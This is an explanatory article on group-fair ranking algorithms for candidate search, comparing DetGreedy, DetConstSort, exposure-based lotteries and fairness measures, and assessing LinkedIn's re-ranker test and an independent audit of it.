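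For the pool of ten, DetRelaxed produces M1, W1, M2, M3, W2. It moves W1 up to second place because the minimum count for women rises at place 3, while the minimum for men doesn't rise until place 4. It selects the same five people as DetGreedy, but NDCG falls from 0.964 to 0.954. Moving W1 up early has no benefit here, because DetGreedy always meets the minimums when there are only two groups.

DetConstSort can reorder candidates it has already placed. It moves a counter through the positions until a group's minimum count rises, then adds that group's next candidate to the end of the list and records the counter's value as the latest position that candidate may occupy. The new candidate then moves up past lower-scoring ones, as long as this doesn't push any of them beyond their own latest position.

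In the pool, M1 enters at a count of two and W1 at three. M2 enters at four and moves ahead of W1, who may go as low as third. M3 enters at five but can't pass W1, because that would push her to fourth. W2 also enters at five, and the resulting list is the same as DetGreedy's.

Geyik and colleagues proved that DetConstSort always returns a feasible ranking. The minimum counts for the first k places never add up to more than k, so a new candidate always fits at or before their latest permitted place, and the swaps never move anyone past theirs. In the example with four groups, the candidate from D is placed first and the one from C sixth, because members of A and B need the places in between.

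### The simulations

To compare the algorithms, Geyik and colleagues generated 100,000 random sets of target shares for each number of groups from two to ten. For each set they drew ten collections of candidates, with 100 people per group and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each algorithm then produced a list of 100 from each collection, which made a million ranking tasks for each number of groups.

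With two or three groups, all four algorithms met every minimum count. With four or more, DetGreedy missed some, and it missed them at more positions as the number of groups grew. DetCons and DetRelaxed never missed one, although nobody has proved that they always meet the minimums with four or more groups. DetGreedy had clearly the highest NDCG. DetConstSort came next, slightly ahead of DetCons and DetRelaxed, but those two kept group shares slightly closer to their targets over the whole list.

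These results are strong evidence about feasibility because the random targets covered a great many combinations. They are weaker evidence about how much quality to expect to lose in hiring, because every simulated group had the same distribution of scores. This means the algorithms lost quality only because the random targets differed from the equal shares that ranking by score would give.

### Strong candidates pushed down the list

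NDCG averages over the whole list, so it can stay high even when one person loses many places. Zehlike and colleagues tested FA\*IR on scores from the SAT, the US college admissions test, choosing 1,500 of 1.6 million test takers with a 60% target for women. NDCG was 0.9996, but the worst-affected man fell 365 places. The women who moved ahead of him had scored lower by less than 2% of the score range, so the average hardly changed. A recruiter who reads only the first 100 names would miss any candidate who fell that far.

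Gorantla, Deshpande and Louis (2020), in *On the Problem of Underranking in Group-Fair Ranking*, propose a measure of this loss called *underranking*. A list has underranking γ if nobody's new place is more than γ times their place in the original order. In DetGreedy's full list for the pool, M4 falls from fourth to sixth and M5 from fifth to seventh, so γ is 1.5.

Some underranking is unavoidable. If the 100 best candidates are all men and men may hold only 60% of the places, the hundredth man must fall to about place 166. In general, a group with a ceiling of α that fills the top of the original order has an underranking of about 1/α, and Gorantla and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Underranking is worst for small groups. If a group with a 5% target supplies the two best candidates in the pool, DetGreedy puts only one of them in the first 20 places and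 the other at place 21. An operator can avoid this by dropping the ceilings for small groups, as long as the floors for the other groups leave enough room.

Gorantla and colleagues' own algorithm first limits how far anyone can fall. Suppose it works in blocks of five places, and the smallest ceiling on any group's share is 40%. It puts the top two people in places 1 and 2, the next two in places 6 and 7, and so on, which leaves three gaps in each block. At this point nobody is more than 2.5 times as far down as before. It then fills the gaps from the top, choosing people whose groups are short of their floors. This step only moves people up, so the limit still holds.

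They also replace prefixes with windows, meaning any run of k consecutive places. If the first few candidates on a list take other jobs, the rest of the list still satisfies the constraint, which floors on prefixes don't guarantee. The guarantee is approximate, and the error grows as windows get shorter. With two groups, floors of 40% and ceilings of 60%, a group's count in a window of 100 places may fall 22% below the floor, to about 31 people. In a window of ten, the allowed error is larger than the floor itself, so there is no guarantee. For separate blocks, such as pages of ten results, the algorithm can meet the bounds exactly if they come to whole numbers.

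### Sharing the places between near-equals

A lottery could also give two women with scores of 0.65 and 0.64 each a chance at the last place reserved for women on the first page. But many randomised methods meet the minimum count for each group only on average. The number from each group in the first k places typically varies by about √k, or about three people on a page of ten.

*Sampling Individually-Fair Rankings that are Always Group Fair* (Gorantla, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that draws lists at random, every one of which meets the group constraints. The operator sets each person's minimum probability of appearing on each page or block, and the algorithm looks for the highest-quality mixture of lists that satisfies both requirements. The maxmin lottery of García-Soriano and Bonchi instead aims to help the worst-off person.

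With blocks of two places, their method reaches at least 81% of the best possible utility, weighted by attention, when two groups must have equal representation. For blocks of k places, the guaranteed fraction is the average attention in the block divided by the attention of the first place, which is 45% for pages of ten. In their experiments, the loss was at most 6% compared with other methods. With the lottery, a recruiter must still accept that the same search can return a different order tomorrow, and a rejected candidate may find it hard to understand why chance played a part.

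### Several rankings and tied candidates

An employer may need to merge rankings from each member of a hiring panel. Ando and Yokoi proved that finding the fair list that reverses the fewest pairs is NP-hard even for two rankings, which are easy to merge without quotas. Part of the problem is easier when distance is the number of places people move. Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Fairness in Aggregation* and give the first efficient exact algorithm for a shortlist with floors and ceilings. For a ranking of all the candidates, they guarantee a total distance of at most twice the best possible, compared with three times for earlier methods. However, their floors apply at only one k, so the women on the shortlist can all be at the bottom of it.

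Panels and coarse scores also produce ties. Breaking them arbitrarily, for instance by database order, can favour one group, as Nigam, Springael and Sörensen point out in *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026). Their algorithm can keep, create or break ties. It looks for the list closest to the original in which a woman is as likely to be above a man as below him. Allowing ties makes the search much larger, since ten candidates can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways without ties and 102 million ways with ties allowed. The exact version handles lists of about 100 people, and there is a faster approximate version. The method compares only two groups and doesn't set minimum counts.

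An operator who sets minimum counts for a ranked list with ties should count everyone up to and including each tied set. Minimums applied to each tied set separately can have almost no effect. If every set has one person, a 50% minimum for women rounds down to zero, so a list of four men followed by four women would pass.

### Attributes without groups, such as age

Minimum counts also require the operator to divide people into groups, and age has no natural dividing lines. A cut-off at 40 groups a 41-year-old with a 64-year-old but not with a 39-year-old. *Fair Bubble Sort* (Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2026) avoids cut-offs by comparing every pair of candidates and counting how often the older one ranks lower and how often higher. By this measure, a list is perfectly fair if the two counts are equal.

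Their algorithm starts from the order by score and swaps neighbours until the counts are close enough. Suppose four candidates, from the highest score to the lowest, are 28, 35, 44 and 59 years old. The older person ranks lower in all six pairs. Each swap of a younger person with the older one just below reverses one pair, so three swaps balance the counts. Ferrara and colleagues proved that the algorithm always reverses as few pairs as possible, whichever eligible neighbours it swaps.

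The choice of swaps still matters to the candidates. One set of three swaps ranks the candidates aged 35, 59, 28 and 44 in that order. Another ranks them 35, 44, 59 and 28, which moves the best scorer from first place to last. A second version of the algorithm therefore swaps the neighbours with the closest scores first. It isn't always optimal, but in nearly 700,000 small cases its cost was never more than 1.46 times the lowest possible.

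On four real datasets, Fair Bubble Sort reached the same level of fairness as DetConstSort with two to ten age bands or FA\*IR with two, while staying closer to the original order. Some advantage was to be expected, because the comparison uses the measure that Fair Bubble Sort is designed to improve. A more serious problem is that the measure covers the whole list, so, like a minimum set for the whole list, it does little for a recruiter who stops early. For example, a list of nine people aged 30, 28, 26, 60, 56, 52, 48, 44 and 40 counts as perfectly balanced because the older person comes first in 18 pairs and the younger in the other 18, yet the three youngest hold the first three places. The method also handles only one attribute at a time.

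### What speaks for each algorithm

LinkedIn chose DetGreedy for its recruiter search partly because it was simple to build. Geyik and colleagues also wanted a live test, and they chose a single algorithm because splitting users among several would have made differences harder to detect. LinkedIn's gender field has at most three values, so the algorithm's weakness with four groups did not apply. LinkedIn re-ranks after each of its two scoring stages so that the first stage doesn't send the second too few women to meet its minimum counts. In the live test, 95% of searches gave feasible rankings, up from 33%.

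DetConstSort is the better default for an operator with four or more groups and strict minimum counts, such as one who combines gender with age bands. Its rule is harder to explain to a recruiter than DetGreedy's, but its guarantee holds for any number of groups. DetCons and DetRelaxed make sense mainly when the operator cares more about staying close to the targets than about ranking by score.

| Algorithm | Groups | Guarantee | Best reason to choose it |
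|---|---|---|---|
| FA\*IR | One protected group and everyone else | Its own looser floors in every prefix | Changes the order least and never caps the protected group |
| DetGreedy | Any number | All floors, with up to three groups | Simple, with the highest NDCG in the simulations |
| DetCons, DetRelaxed | Any number | Proved for up to three groups, with no failures in simulations of up to ten | Stay closest to the target shares |
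| DetConstSort | Any number | All floors, with any number of groups | Strict floors for many groups |
| Gorantla and colleagues' re-ranker | Any number | Floors in blocks, and a limit on each person's fall | Protects strong individual candidates |
| Fair Bubble Sort | One numerical attribute | Balance over the whole list only | Needs no age bands |

All the algorithms with minimum counts assume that enough people from each group are available. When a group runs out, Geyik and colleagues suggest taking the next person from another group, so the list falls short of the minimum from that position on.

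## Sharing out attention instead of places

Minimum counts treat all the places in a prefix alike, so a list can meet every minimum and still give one group much less attention. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) describes six applicants for a software engineering job, three men and three women. Each applicant's score is their relevance, the probability that an employer running the search would find them suitable. The table uses the logarithmic attention formula, 1/log₂(rank + 1).

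| Applicant | Relevance | Attention when ranked by score | Average attention with a coin toss (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (man) | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Q (man) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| R (man) | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| S (woman) | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| T (woman) | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| U (woman) | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

When candidates are ranked by score, the men receive an average attention of 0.71 and the women 0.39, although their average relevance differs by only 0.03. Requiring at least 50% women in every prefix, rounded down, gives the order P, S, Q, T, R, U. This ranking meets the requirement, but the men still average 0.63 and the women 0.47, and a man comes first in every search.

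No single ranking can give the two groups equal attention. First place attracts so much that whichever group holds it gets at least 12% more attention than the other, even if its other two members come last. Singh and Joachims therefore have the system draw the ranking at random, with probabilities chosen to divide attention fairly on average.

### A table of probabilities

Searching through all possible orders would take too long, because their number grows so fast with the number of candidates. Singh and Joachims use a smaller object, a table with one row per candidate and one column per place. The entry Pᵢⱼ is the probability that candidate i takes place j. Every row adds up to 1 because each candidate must go somewhere, and every column adds up to 1 because someone must fill each place. If uᵢ is the candidate's relevance and vⱼ is the attention that place j receives, then

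- attention of candidate i = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ
- expected utility = Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ

Utility here weights each score by attention, as NDCG does. Both formulas are linear in the unknown probabilities, so finding the best table is a *linear program*. This is like the integer programs for overlapping groups, except that it allows fractions, so standard software solves it quickly. The operator adds the fairness requirement as one more linear equation.

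### Three definitions of a fair share

The simplest equation, *demographic parity*, requires the same average attention per member in each group. For the six applicants, one best solution is to toss a coin between the order P, S, Q, T, R, U and the order S, P, T, Q, U, R. Neighbours such as P and S trade places between the two orders, so both groups average 0.55. This lowers utility by 0.4%.

Demographic parity ignores relevance, so it can lose far more utility. Singh and Joachims lower the women's relevance to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and leave the men's at about 0.8. The program returns the same coin toss, which now loses about a fifth of the utility.

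Their second equation, which they call the *disparate treatment* constraint, makes each group's average attention proportional to its average relevance. The men's average relevance is 0.80 and the women's is 0.77, so the men should get 4% more attention on average. The system can do this by showing the list with P first in 57% of searches and the list with S first in the other 43%.

The third rule, *disparate impact*, makes clicks proportional to relevance. Singh and Joachims estimate clicks as attention multiplied by relevance. Suppose one group is two-thirds as relevant as the other. Under disparate treatment, its members get two-thirds as much attention and so about 44% as many clicks. Under disparate impact, they should get two-thirds as many clicks, which takes roughly equal attention. The third rule therefore comes close to demographic parity when the members of each group are similar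 in relevance.

The names come from US discrimination law, but they mean something different there. In law, disparate treatment means intentional discrimination, and an operator who reorders candidates by sex to satisfy any of these equations could face that claim.

The second rule sometimes has no solution. With three men and three women, putting all the men first gives them 1.82 times the women's attention, and no order can give them more. If the men are 40 times as relevant, as in the altered example, attention can't be proportional to relevance. Singh and Joachims suggest adding more people to the list, which widens the range of possible ratios. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Effect of Outliers in Fair Ranking*, Sarvi, Heuss and colleagues (2021) applied the program to two sets of academic searches, and it found no solution for 47% of the queries in one and 46% in the other. They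 left those queries in their original order until they relaxed the requirement that rows and columns add up exactly.

All three rules compare groups, so attention can still drop steeply within each group. In the coin toss, P gets more than twice as much attention as R, who is only 0.02 less relevant. An operator who objects to this can treat each person as a group of one and require attention proportional to relevance. For the six applicants, this lowers utility by 0.7% instead of 0.4%.

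### From probabilities to lists

A recruiter needs a list, so the system has to turn the table of probabilities into a lottery over actual rankings. A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann shows that this is always possible. The procedure finds a ranking that uses only entries above zero, takes the smallest of those entries as that ranking's probability, subtracts it from each entry the ranking uses, and repeats. Each round reduces at least one entry to zero, so the process ends. For N applicants, it needs at most (N − 1)² + 1 rankings, which is 26 for six applicants and 9,802 for 100.

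Different lotteries can fit the same table. Instead of tossing one coin for the whole list, the system could toss a separate coin for each of the three pairs. This would produce eight possible lists and give every applicant the same chances as before.

Singh and Joachims advise tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same order. This avoids confusion, but a company with one recruiter might then see P ahead of S every time it runs this search.

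### Evening out attention over many searches

Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, reach a similar goal without a lottery. Their system tracks how much attention each person has received and how much they deserved based on their relevance, and it adjusts the ranking in each new search to reduce the gap. Researchers call this *amortised fairness*.

For every search, the method converts attention and relevance into shares that each add up to 1. It measures unfairness by taking the gap between each person's total attention and total relevance, then adding up the gaps. For each new search, an integer program picks the order that minimizes this sum while keeping the list's NDCG above a limit the operator sets.

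Biega and colleagues also test a simpler rule, which ranks the people who are owed the most attention first and has no quality limit. Suppose three employers in a row run the search for the six applicants. The first sees them ranked by score, which gives an unfairness of 0.30. U is now owed the most attention and P has had too much, so the second employer sees the list reversed. Unfairness is then 0.31, whereas repeating the first list would have raised it to 0.61. The third employer sees R first and S second. The reversed list has an NDCG of 0.985, so these employers lose little, but only because the applicants' scores are so close.

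The method works less well when scores differ widely. On generated data in which relevance fell exponentially with rank and only the first place received attention, the program couldn't change the ranking without pushing NDCG below 0.5.

Biega and colleagues also tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, ranked by guest ratings. They repeated the same search 20,000 times. When the list stayed in score order, unfairness grew by the same amount with each search. With a loose quality limit, or none, the method kept unfairness from growing. If only the top listing gets attention, unfairness returns close to zero each time every listing has had a turn in first place, which takes 1,728 searches for Geneva's 1,728 listings.

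Few job seekers can wait that long. In a test on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, where each person appeared in few rankings, Biega and colleagues found that the method needed a longer period to share attention fairly. A candidate may appear in a handful of searches and then take a job, or give up, before the system has made up for any attention they missed.

Adding up attention across searches also assumes that all of it is worth the same. *What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a high place can be harmful if the query is unfavourable, as in a search for bad doctors. A system could balance its totals by giving women most of the attention in unfavourable searches and men most of it in favourable ones. Balagopalan and colleagues call this "fairwashing", and they found that measures which ignored the nature of the query often made rankings look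 fairer than they were. They propose multiplying attention and relevance by a positive or negative value for each query. In recruitment, the value could reflect pay, so that first place in a search for cleaners does not cancel out last place in a search for surgeons.

They also object to adding up unfairness over everyone, because a small total can hide one person who does very badly, so their version minimises the largest individual gap. On data from a site that rates doctors, it cut that gap by 70%, compared with 28% for the method of Biega and colleagues. On three other datasets, the two methods did about equally well.

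### What one recruiter sees

A lottery can be fair on average even if every list in it is lopsided. If a coin toss decides whether all three men or all three women come first, both groups get an average exposure of 0.55, the same as with the mixed lists. The linear program chooses the mixed lists here only because relevance varies within each group. If every man scored 0.80 and every woman 0.77, all lotteries that satisfy demographic parity would have the same utility, and the program could return the coin toss.

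A guarantee that holds only on average might be acceptable for a platform that runs the same search thousands of times. But an employer who searches and hires once sees only one list, and the women at the bottom of it don't benefit from the average. The sampling algorithm by Gorantla and colleagues avoids this problem by drawing only lists that meet the group counts, with some loss of utility.

### When the attention model is wrong

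An exposure constraint depends on an accurate estimate of how attention falls with rank. Researchers use several formulas, and *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that attention falls fastest when it is the inverse of the rank and slowest under the logarithmic formula. The table applies these two formulas to the pool of ten, along with a third in which attention halves with each place down the ranking. It shows the average man's attention as a multiple of the average woman's. Under the disparate treatment rule, that multiple should be 1.3, because the men's scores average 0.80 and the women's 0.61.

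| How attention falls with rank | Ranked by score | Feasible ranking (40% floors) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/log₂(rank + 1) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 1/rank | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Halves at each place | 23 | 3.5 |

Under the logarithmic formula, the floors alone nearly achieve proportional attention. If attention halves at each place, the same list gives men almost three times too much attention relative to women. Some lotteries are less sensitive to the choice of formula than single lists are. The coin toss for the six applicants satisfies demographic parity under any formula, because each member of a pair is equally likely to get either of the pair's places.

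In *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation in Ranked Lists*, Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019) show that a wrong assumption about how many profiles users look at can reverse the conclusion about which group is disadvantaged. They collected 672 lists of 100 profiles from a dating service. White people held first place in 54% of the lists but made up 48% of the profiles, while Black people appeared more often than expected in the other high places. If users look at only a few profiles, more of the lists disadvantage Black people than favour them. If users look at 30% to 45% of the profiles, more of the lists favour Black people than disadvantage them. The researchers inferred race from photographs and present the case as an illustration, not an audit.

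They also criticise the logarithmic formula because, on a list of 100, it gives the last eight results combined more attention than the first result. It has no adjustable setting, so it models someone hiring a nurse and someone looking for a film trailer as reading a list the same way.

Page layout also affects how attention is shared. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2023) cites eye-tracking research which found that people viewing a grid skip whole rows and that their attention falls more slowly than in a list. The paper's fairness scores changed with the layout. Because a phone may drop columns or move items to the next row, an operator who calibrates a constraint on a desktop list can't assume it holds in the mobile app.

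Attention also depends on what else is on the page. Sarvi and colleagues used webcams to track the eyes of 40 university students and staff as they read results pages. On a shopping page without an unusual item, people mostly read from top to bottom. When the third item had a higher price, more details and sales tags, people looked at it most often and usually first, and the items at the top got less attention. On a page of scientific papers, a conspicuous fourth result also held people's gaze longest, but it changed the reading order less. The study used only one page of each kind, so it shows that the effect exists but not how large it usually is. The only profile with a photograph could plausibly draw a recruiter's attention in the same way.

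Sarvi and colleagues responded by adding a penalty to the linear program for placing conspicuous items near the top. In their academic search data, this removed about 83% of such items from the first ten places. NDCG barely changed because, judging by clicks, around 90% of the conspicuous papers were irrelevant. The same penalty would be hard to defend in hiring, where a candidate may stand out because they are exceptional.

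When a list contains a conspicuous item, nobody can say how attention is divided within it, so nobody can say whether a lottery that includes such lists is fair. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke, 2022) presents a method for making these lists less common. An item stands out only beside particular neighbours, and many different lotteries can give every item the same chance of each position. The method therefore changes which items appear together, and it reduced the number of lists with a conspicuous item without reducing utility or measured fairness.

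Heuss and colleagues also warn that the mistake can distort relevance scores. Systems that learn from clicks correct for position by assuming how many people saw each result. If a conspicuous candidate gets more attention than assumed, the system counts the extra clicks as evidence of relevance and raises that candidate's score.

### When the scores are wrong

Two of the three constraints, and amortised fairness, treat the score as measuring how much attention a person deserves. If the scores underrate a group, these methods give it too little attention even when their fairness criteria are met. In the pool of ten, men deserve 31% more attention than women according to the recorded scores. If the system records women at 0.8 of their true scores, the correct figure is 4%.

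The same doubt applies to the six applicants. Singh and Joachims note that the gap of 0.03 could exist because 3% of the employers are biased against women, which their method does not address. Demographic parity avoids this problem because the groups' shares of attention don't depend on scores. Biega and colleagues also recommend equal attention for everyone when an operator suspects bias and cannot confidently correct it. But as the altered example showed, equal attention can waste much of the list if the difference in relevance is real.

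### Choosing between counts and attention

Exposure constraints suit platforms where the same people appear in many searches and each appearance brings some benefit, such as sites for freelancers or holiday lettings. These platforms can also estimate their own attention curve by experiment, for example by swapping results and comparing clicks. The case for exposure constraints is strongest when scores are close, because reordering then barely lowers the quality of the ranking.

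Attention can also be divided more finely than places. Floors don't guarantee a group with a 3% target share any of the first 33 places, but a lottery can put one of its members first in 3% of searches.

For a single vacancy, constraints on counts usually work better than constraints on exposure. An employer can check a minimum count on the one list it received, but checking an exposure constraint requires the lottery's probabilities and a model of how recruiters read. Attention may also be the wrong thing to share. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) argues that exposure alone can be a poor proxy for what the ranked party gains, and in hiring a candidate gains little when recruiters look at their profile but don't offer an interview.

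The choice makes no difference if the recruiter interviews everyone in the first five places and nobody else, because each of those places is worth the same. Equal average attention then means interviewing the same fraction of each group. In the pool of ten, that is three of the six men and two of the four women, which is what the floor of two already requires.

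## Measuring a ranking, and what happened at LinkedIn

An operator who has set targets and chosen an algorithm still needs to check the lists it produces, and outsiders may want to check them without access to the system. Most measures compare each group's share of the top places with a target share. They weigh the gaps differently, so which of two lists counts as fairer can depend on the measure.

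### Discounted differences

The three measures that Yang and Stoyanovich proposed all compare the protected group's representation at every tenth place with its representation in the whole list. They divide each gap by log₂ of the place, add up the results, and divide by the largest total that any order of the same people could give. The result is 0 if the group has its overall share at every cut-off and 1 for the worst possible order. The measures differ only in how they express the gap:

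- *rND* takes the difference between the group's share of the first i places and its share of the whole list, ignoring the sign.
- *rKL* takes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of proportions. If P is a group's share of the first i places and Q its share of the whole list, the divergence is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all groups.
- *rRD* takes the ratio of protected to other people in the first i places and subtracts the same ratio for the whole list, again ignoring the sign.

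Cut-offs at every tenth place don't capture the order within a page of ten. A list of 100 that puts six men before four women on every page gets a perfect 0 on all three measures. The pool of ten candidates would have only one cut-off, at the end of the list, where the shares are the same in any order, so the calculations below use every second place instead.

### Skew, MinSkew and NDKL

Geyik and colleagues wanted something that LinkedIn could explain more easily. The *skew* of a group over the first k places is

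ln(the group's share of the first k places ÷ its target share).

A skew of 0 means the group has its target share, and a negative skew means it has less. Because skew is a logarithm, a group with twice its target share and a group with half of it are equally far from 0, at 0.69 and −0.69.

This figure is wrong in the paper's own example, where men hold 20 of the first 100 places against a target of 40. The paper gives ln(0.5) as about −0.3, but the correct value is −0.69, and −0.30 is the base-10 logarithm of 0.5. The definition specifies natural logarithms, so this is probably a slip, but it leaves some doubt about which base the paper's other figures use.

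*MinSkew* is the lowest skew of any group, so it measures how far the most underrepresented group falls below its share. It can't be above 0, because if one group has more than its share, another must have less. If a group has nobody in the first k places, its skew is the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. Geyik and colleagues note that the formula then needs an adjustment, and the size of that adjustment can strongly affect an average over many searches.

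*NDKL* summarizes the whole list as a weighted average of the KL divergence at every position, with the same weights as NDCG. Geyik and colleagues also count the prefixes in which some group falls below its floor, and they call a search result representative only if that count is zero.

The table applies all of these to three orders of the pool. The first is by score, and the second is DetGreedy's feasible ranking. The third puts two women first: W1, W2, M1, M2, M3, M4, M5, W3, M6, W4. The last row is the ratio of the groups' average attention, using the logarithmic formula.

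| Measure | Ideal | By score | DetGreedy | Two women first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rND | 0 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| rKL | 0 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| rRD | 0 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NDKL | 0 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Women's skew, first four places | 0 | undefined | −0.47 | 0.22 |
| MinSkew, first four places | 0 | undefined | −0.47 | −0.18 |
| MinSkew, first five places | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
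| Prefixes that miss a floor | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Men's average attention ÷ women's | 1 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

### Why the measures disagree

DetGreedy's list is fairer than the order by score on every measure, but the measures give different results for the third list. That list is as unfair as the order by score under NDKL, which doesn't distinguish a list that favours women from one that favours men. MinSkew over five places shows no unfairness, since two of the five are women. Only the women's own skew and the attention ratio show that the advantage has moved to the other group, so an operator who wants to know which group is losing out needs one of those two.

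rRD gives the third list the same value as DetGreedy's because of a quirk. When either side of a ratio is empty, Yang and Stoyanovich set the ratio to 0, so two women and no men look the same as two men and no women. They advise using rRD only when the protected group is a minority and the ranking doesn't favour it.

DetGreedy's list meets every floor but doesn't reach 0 on the discounted measures. The first place holds only one person, so it can't match a 40% female share and always produces a large divergence. The first two places account for 95% of the list's NDKL of 0.19. On short lists, these measures therefore mostly reflect rounding, and an operator should compare a list with the best achievable value rather than with 0.

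rND and rKL can also differ on how serious the same gap is. Yang and Stoyanovich ranked criminal defendants by number of prior arrests, with Black people, 51% of the data, as the protected group. rND was 0.23 and rKL was 0.04. The formulas explain most of this difference. In a population that is half Black, the largest possible gap is 50 percentage points. A gap of 11.5 points is 23% of that, but its KL divergence is only 4% of the maximum, because for small gaps the divergence grows with the square of the gap. An operator who adopts a rule such as "investigate anything above 0.1" would investigate under one measure and not under the other.

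Another problem with MinSkew is that its average is negative even for lists that ignore gender. Suppose the first page shows 25 people drawn at random from a large pool that is 40% female. Some pages will have eight women and others twelve, and MinSkew measures the shortfall of whichever sex is underrepresented on each page. The average is about −0.19 for 25 places and −0.09 for 100, so a platform that reports an average MinSkew of −0.1 may or may not have a biased model.

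### Parity across a whole site

Averages over a site can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions. Suppose 40% of the matching candidates are women in each of two searches, one for managers and one for administrators. Women hold two of the first ten places in the first search and six in the second. Across both searches they hold eight of 20 places, exactly their target. Computing MinSkew for each search before averaging, as LinkedIn did, gives −0.55. This shows that there is a problem, but not that women are underrepresented in the manager search and men in the administrator search.

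Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, produced this pattern by simulating a job recommendation site with 8,000 users and 300 offers. Men and women had the same true interests, but the site failed to record some of the women's interest in managerial offers and some of the men's interest in administrative ones. Rankers trained on these records gave men and women recommendations of equal overall quality, measured by NDCG over the first 20 offers, however many interests went unrecorded. But women got worse recommendations for managerial jobs and men for administrative jobs, and both gaps grew as more interests went unrecorded.

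Requiring equal quality within each job category removed the gaps but made recommendations worse for everyone, because the method could only mix the rankers it already had and closed the gaps by moving towards a random order. An operator who finds such a gap would do better to repair the data.

### LinkedIn's live test

In 2018, LinkedIn tested its re-ranker, DetGreedy, for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of people who used Recruiter, its paid search tool. They did not choose to take part. A random half saw lists that DetGreedy had re-ranked by gender. The other half saw candidates ordered by LinkedIn's model, which scores the likelihood of a successful hire.

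Re-ranking raised the share of representative searches from 33% to 95% and moved average MinSkew over the first 100 places from −0.259 to −0.011. If MinSkew uses natural logarithms, the worse-off gender had 77% of its target share before re-ranking and 99% after. If women were the worse-off group with a target of 40 places in 100, they would have had 31 places before and almost 40 after. If the paper used base-10 logarithms, as its faulty example suggests, the worse-off gender started at 55% of its target, or 22 women instead of 31.

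Recruiters in the two halves differed by no more than 1% in how many messages they sent to candidates and how many positive replies they received, and neither difference was statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the re-ranker to all Recruiter users worldwide.

The improvement in representation is strong evidence that the software worked, but it was close to guaranteed because DetGreedy directly enforces the floors that define a representative result. The 95% figure mainly shows that the method works in a large production system. The result on messages is more informative. Re-ranking moved lower-scoring people above higher-scoring ones in many searches, and any drop in replies was too small to detect. This suggests that score differences near the top of LinkedIn's lists had little to do with who would reply.

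The test is much weaker evidence about hiring. LinkedIn reported the total number of messages and not how many went to women, so the totals would have been the same if a recruiter had skipped every woman and scrolled further down for men. A positive reply is also only the start of a hiring process, and the test didn't measure interviews or offers. About a third of searches were already representative, so the re-ranker probably changed them little. If the whole effect fell on the other two-thirds, a 1% change overall would be a 1.5% change in those searches.

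### The independent audit

For several years LinkedIn's own figures were the main evidence about its system. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2025) was the first independent audit of the tool. The researchers worked without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. They used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month, because the full Recruiter product costs many thousands of dollars a year and requires a meeting with a salesperson.

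The cheaper product shows at most 1,000 results per search and 2,000 people a day, and it shows full profiles only for people within three steps of the account holder's network. Everyone else appears as an anonymous "LinkedIn Member", and the auditors had to leave these people out.

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the auditors collected about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches. Forty of the searches were for job titles, such as "civil engineer" and "paralegal", in the New York area, and the auditors collected the first 200 results for each on five consecutive days. The other 38 imitated recruiters' searches. A language model turned real job advertisements into strings of required skills and titles, and the auditors narrowed each string until it returned fewer than 1,000 people. They could then collect the full list and calculate women's share of the pool directly.

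For the job titles, they couldn't see the whole pool, so they estimated the target share in two ways, from the national share of women in the occupation and from women's share of the first 200 results. The national figures produced much larger gaps, so choosing which population to count was a problem at LinkedIn too. Both estimates showed the same pattern, however.

To label gender, the auditors looked up first names in US Social Security records, then used commercial name services for names they couldn't label that way. This left 2.3% of people unlabeled. Two of the auditors then checked 5,700 profiles by full name and photograph and agreed with the automatic label 95% of the time.

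Race was harder to infer. Software that guesses race from names agreed with the auditors on only 65.5% of 400 profiles when it used four categories. Merging these into "non-Hispanic White" and "other" raised agreement to 72%. The auditors agreed with each other on 88% of profiles using the two merged categories, so part of the problem is that people can't reliably judge race from a name and photograph either.

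### What the auditors found

Women were under-represented on the first page of 25 results in nearly all of the specific searches, but the gap had almost disappeared by the third or fourth page. In the job-title searches, the direction of the gap varied with the occupation. Women were under-represented near the top for software developers and construction managers, and men for human resources managers and interior designers.

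The auditors then tested whether LinkedIn still met its own benchmark, an average MinSkew of −0.011. They found −0.360 for the top 25 places and −0.213 for the top 100, equivalent to the worse-off gender getting 70% and 81% of its target share. Random variation between searches and days could not explain these gaps.

This is good evidence that the auditors' lists did not follow strict gender floors. It is weaker evidence that LinkedIn's ranking disadvantages women, because the calculation for random pages showed that an order that ignores gender also misses −0.011 by a wide margin. The auditors provide a better comparison by shuffling the same candidates at random. The table shows women's average skew.

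| First k places | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-title searches | −0.253 | −0.111 | −0.109 | −0.104 |
| Specific searches | −0.144 | −0.095 | −0.093 | −0.090 |
| Random order | −0.105 | −0.089 | −0.100 | −0.072 |

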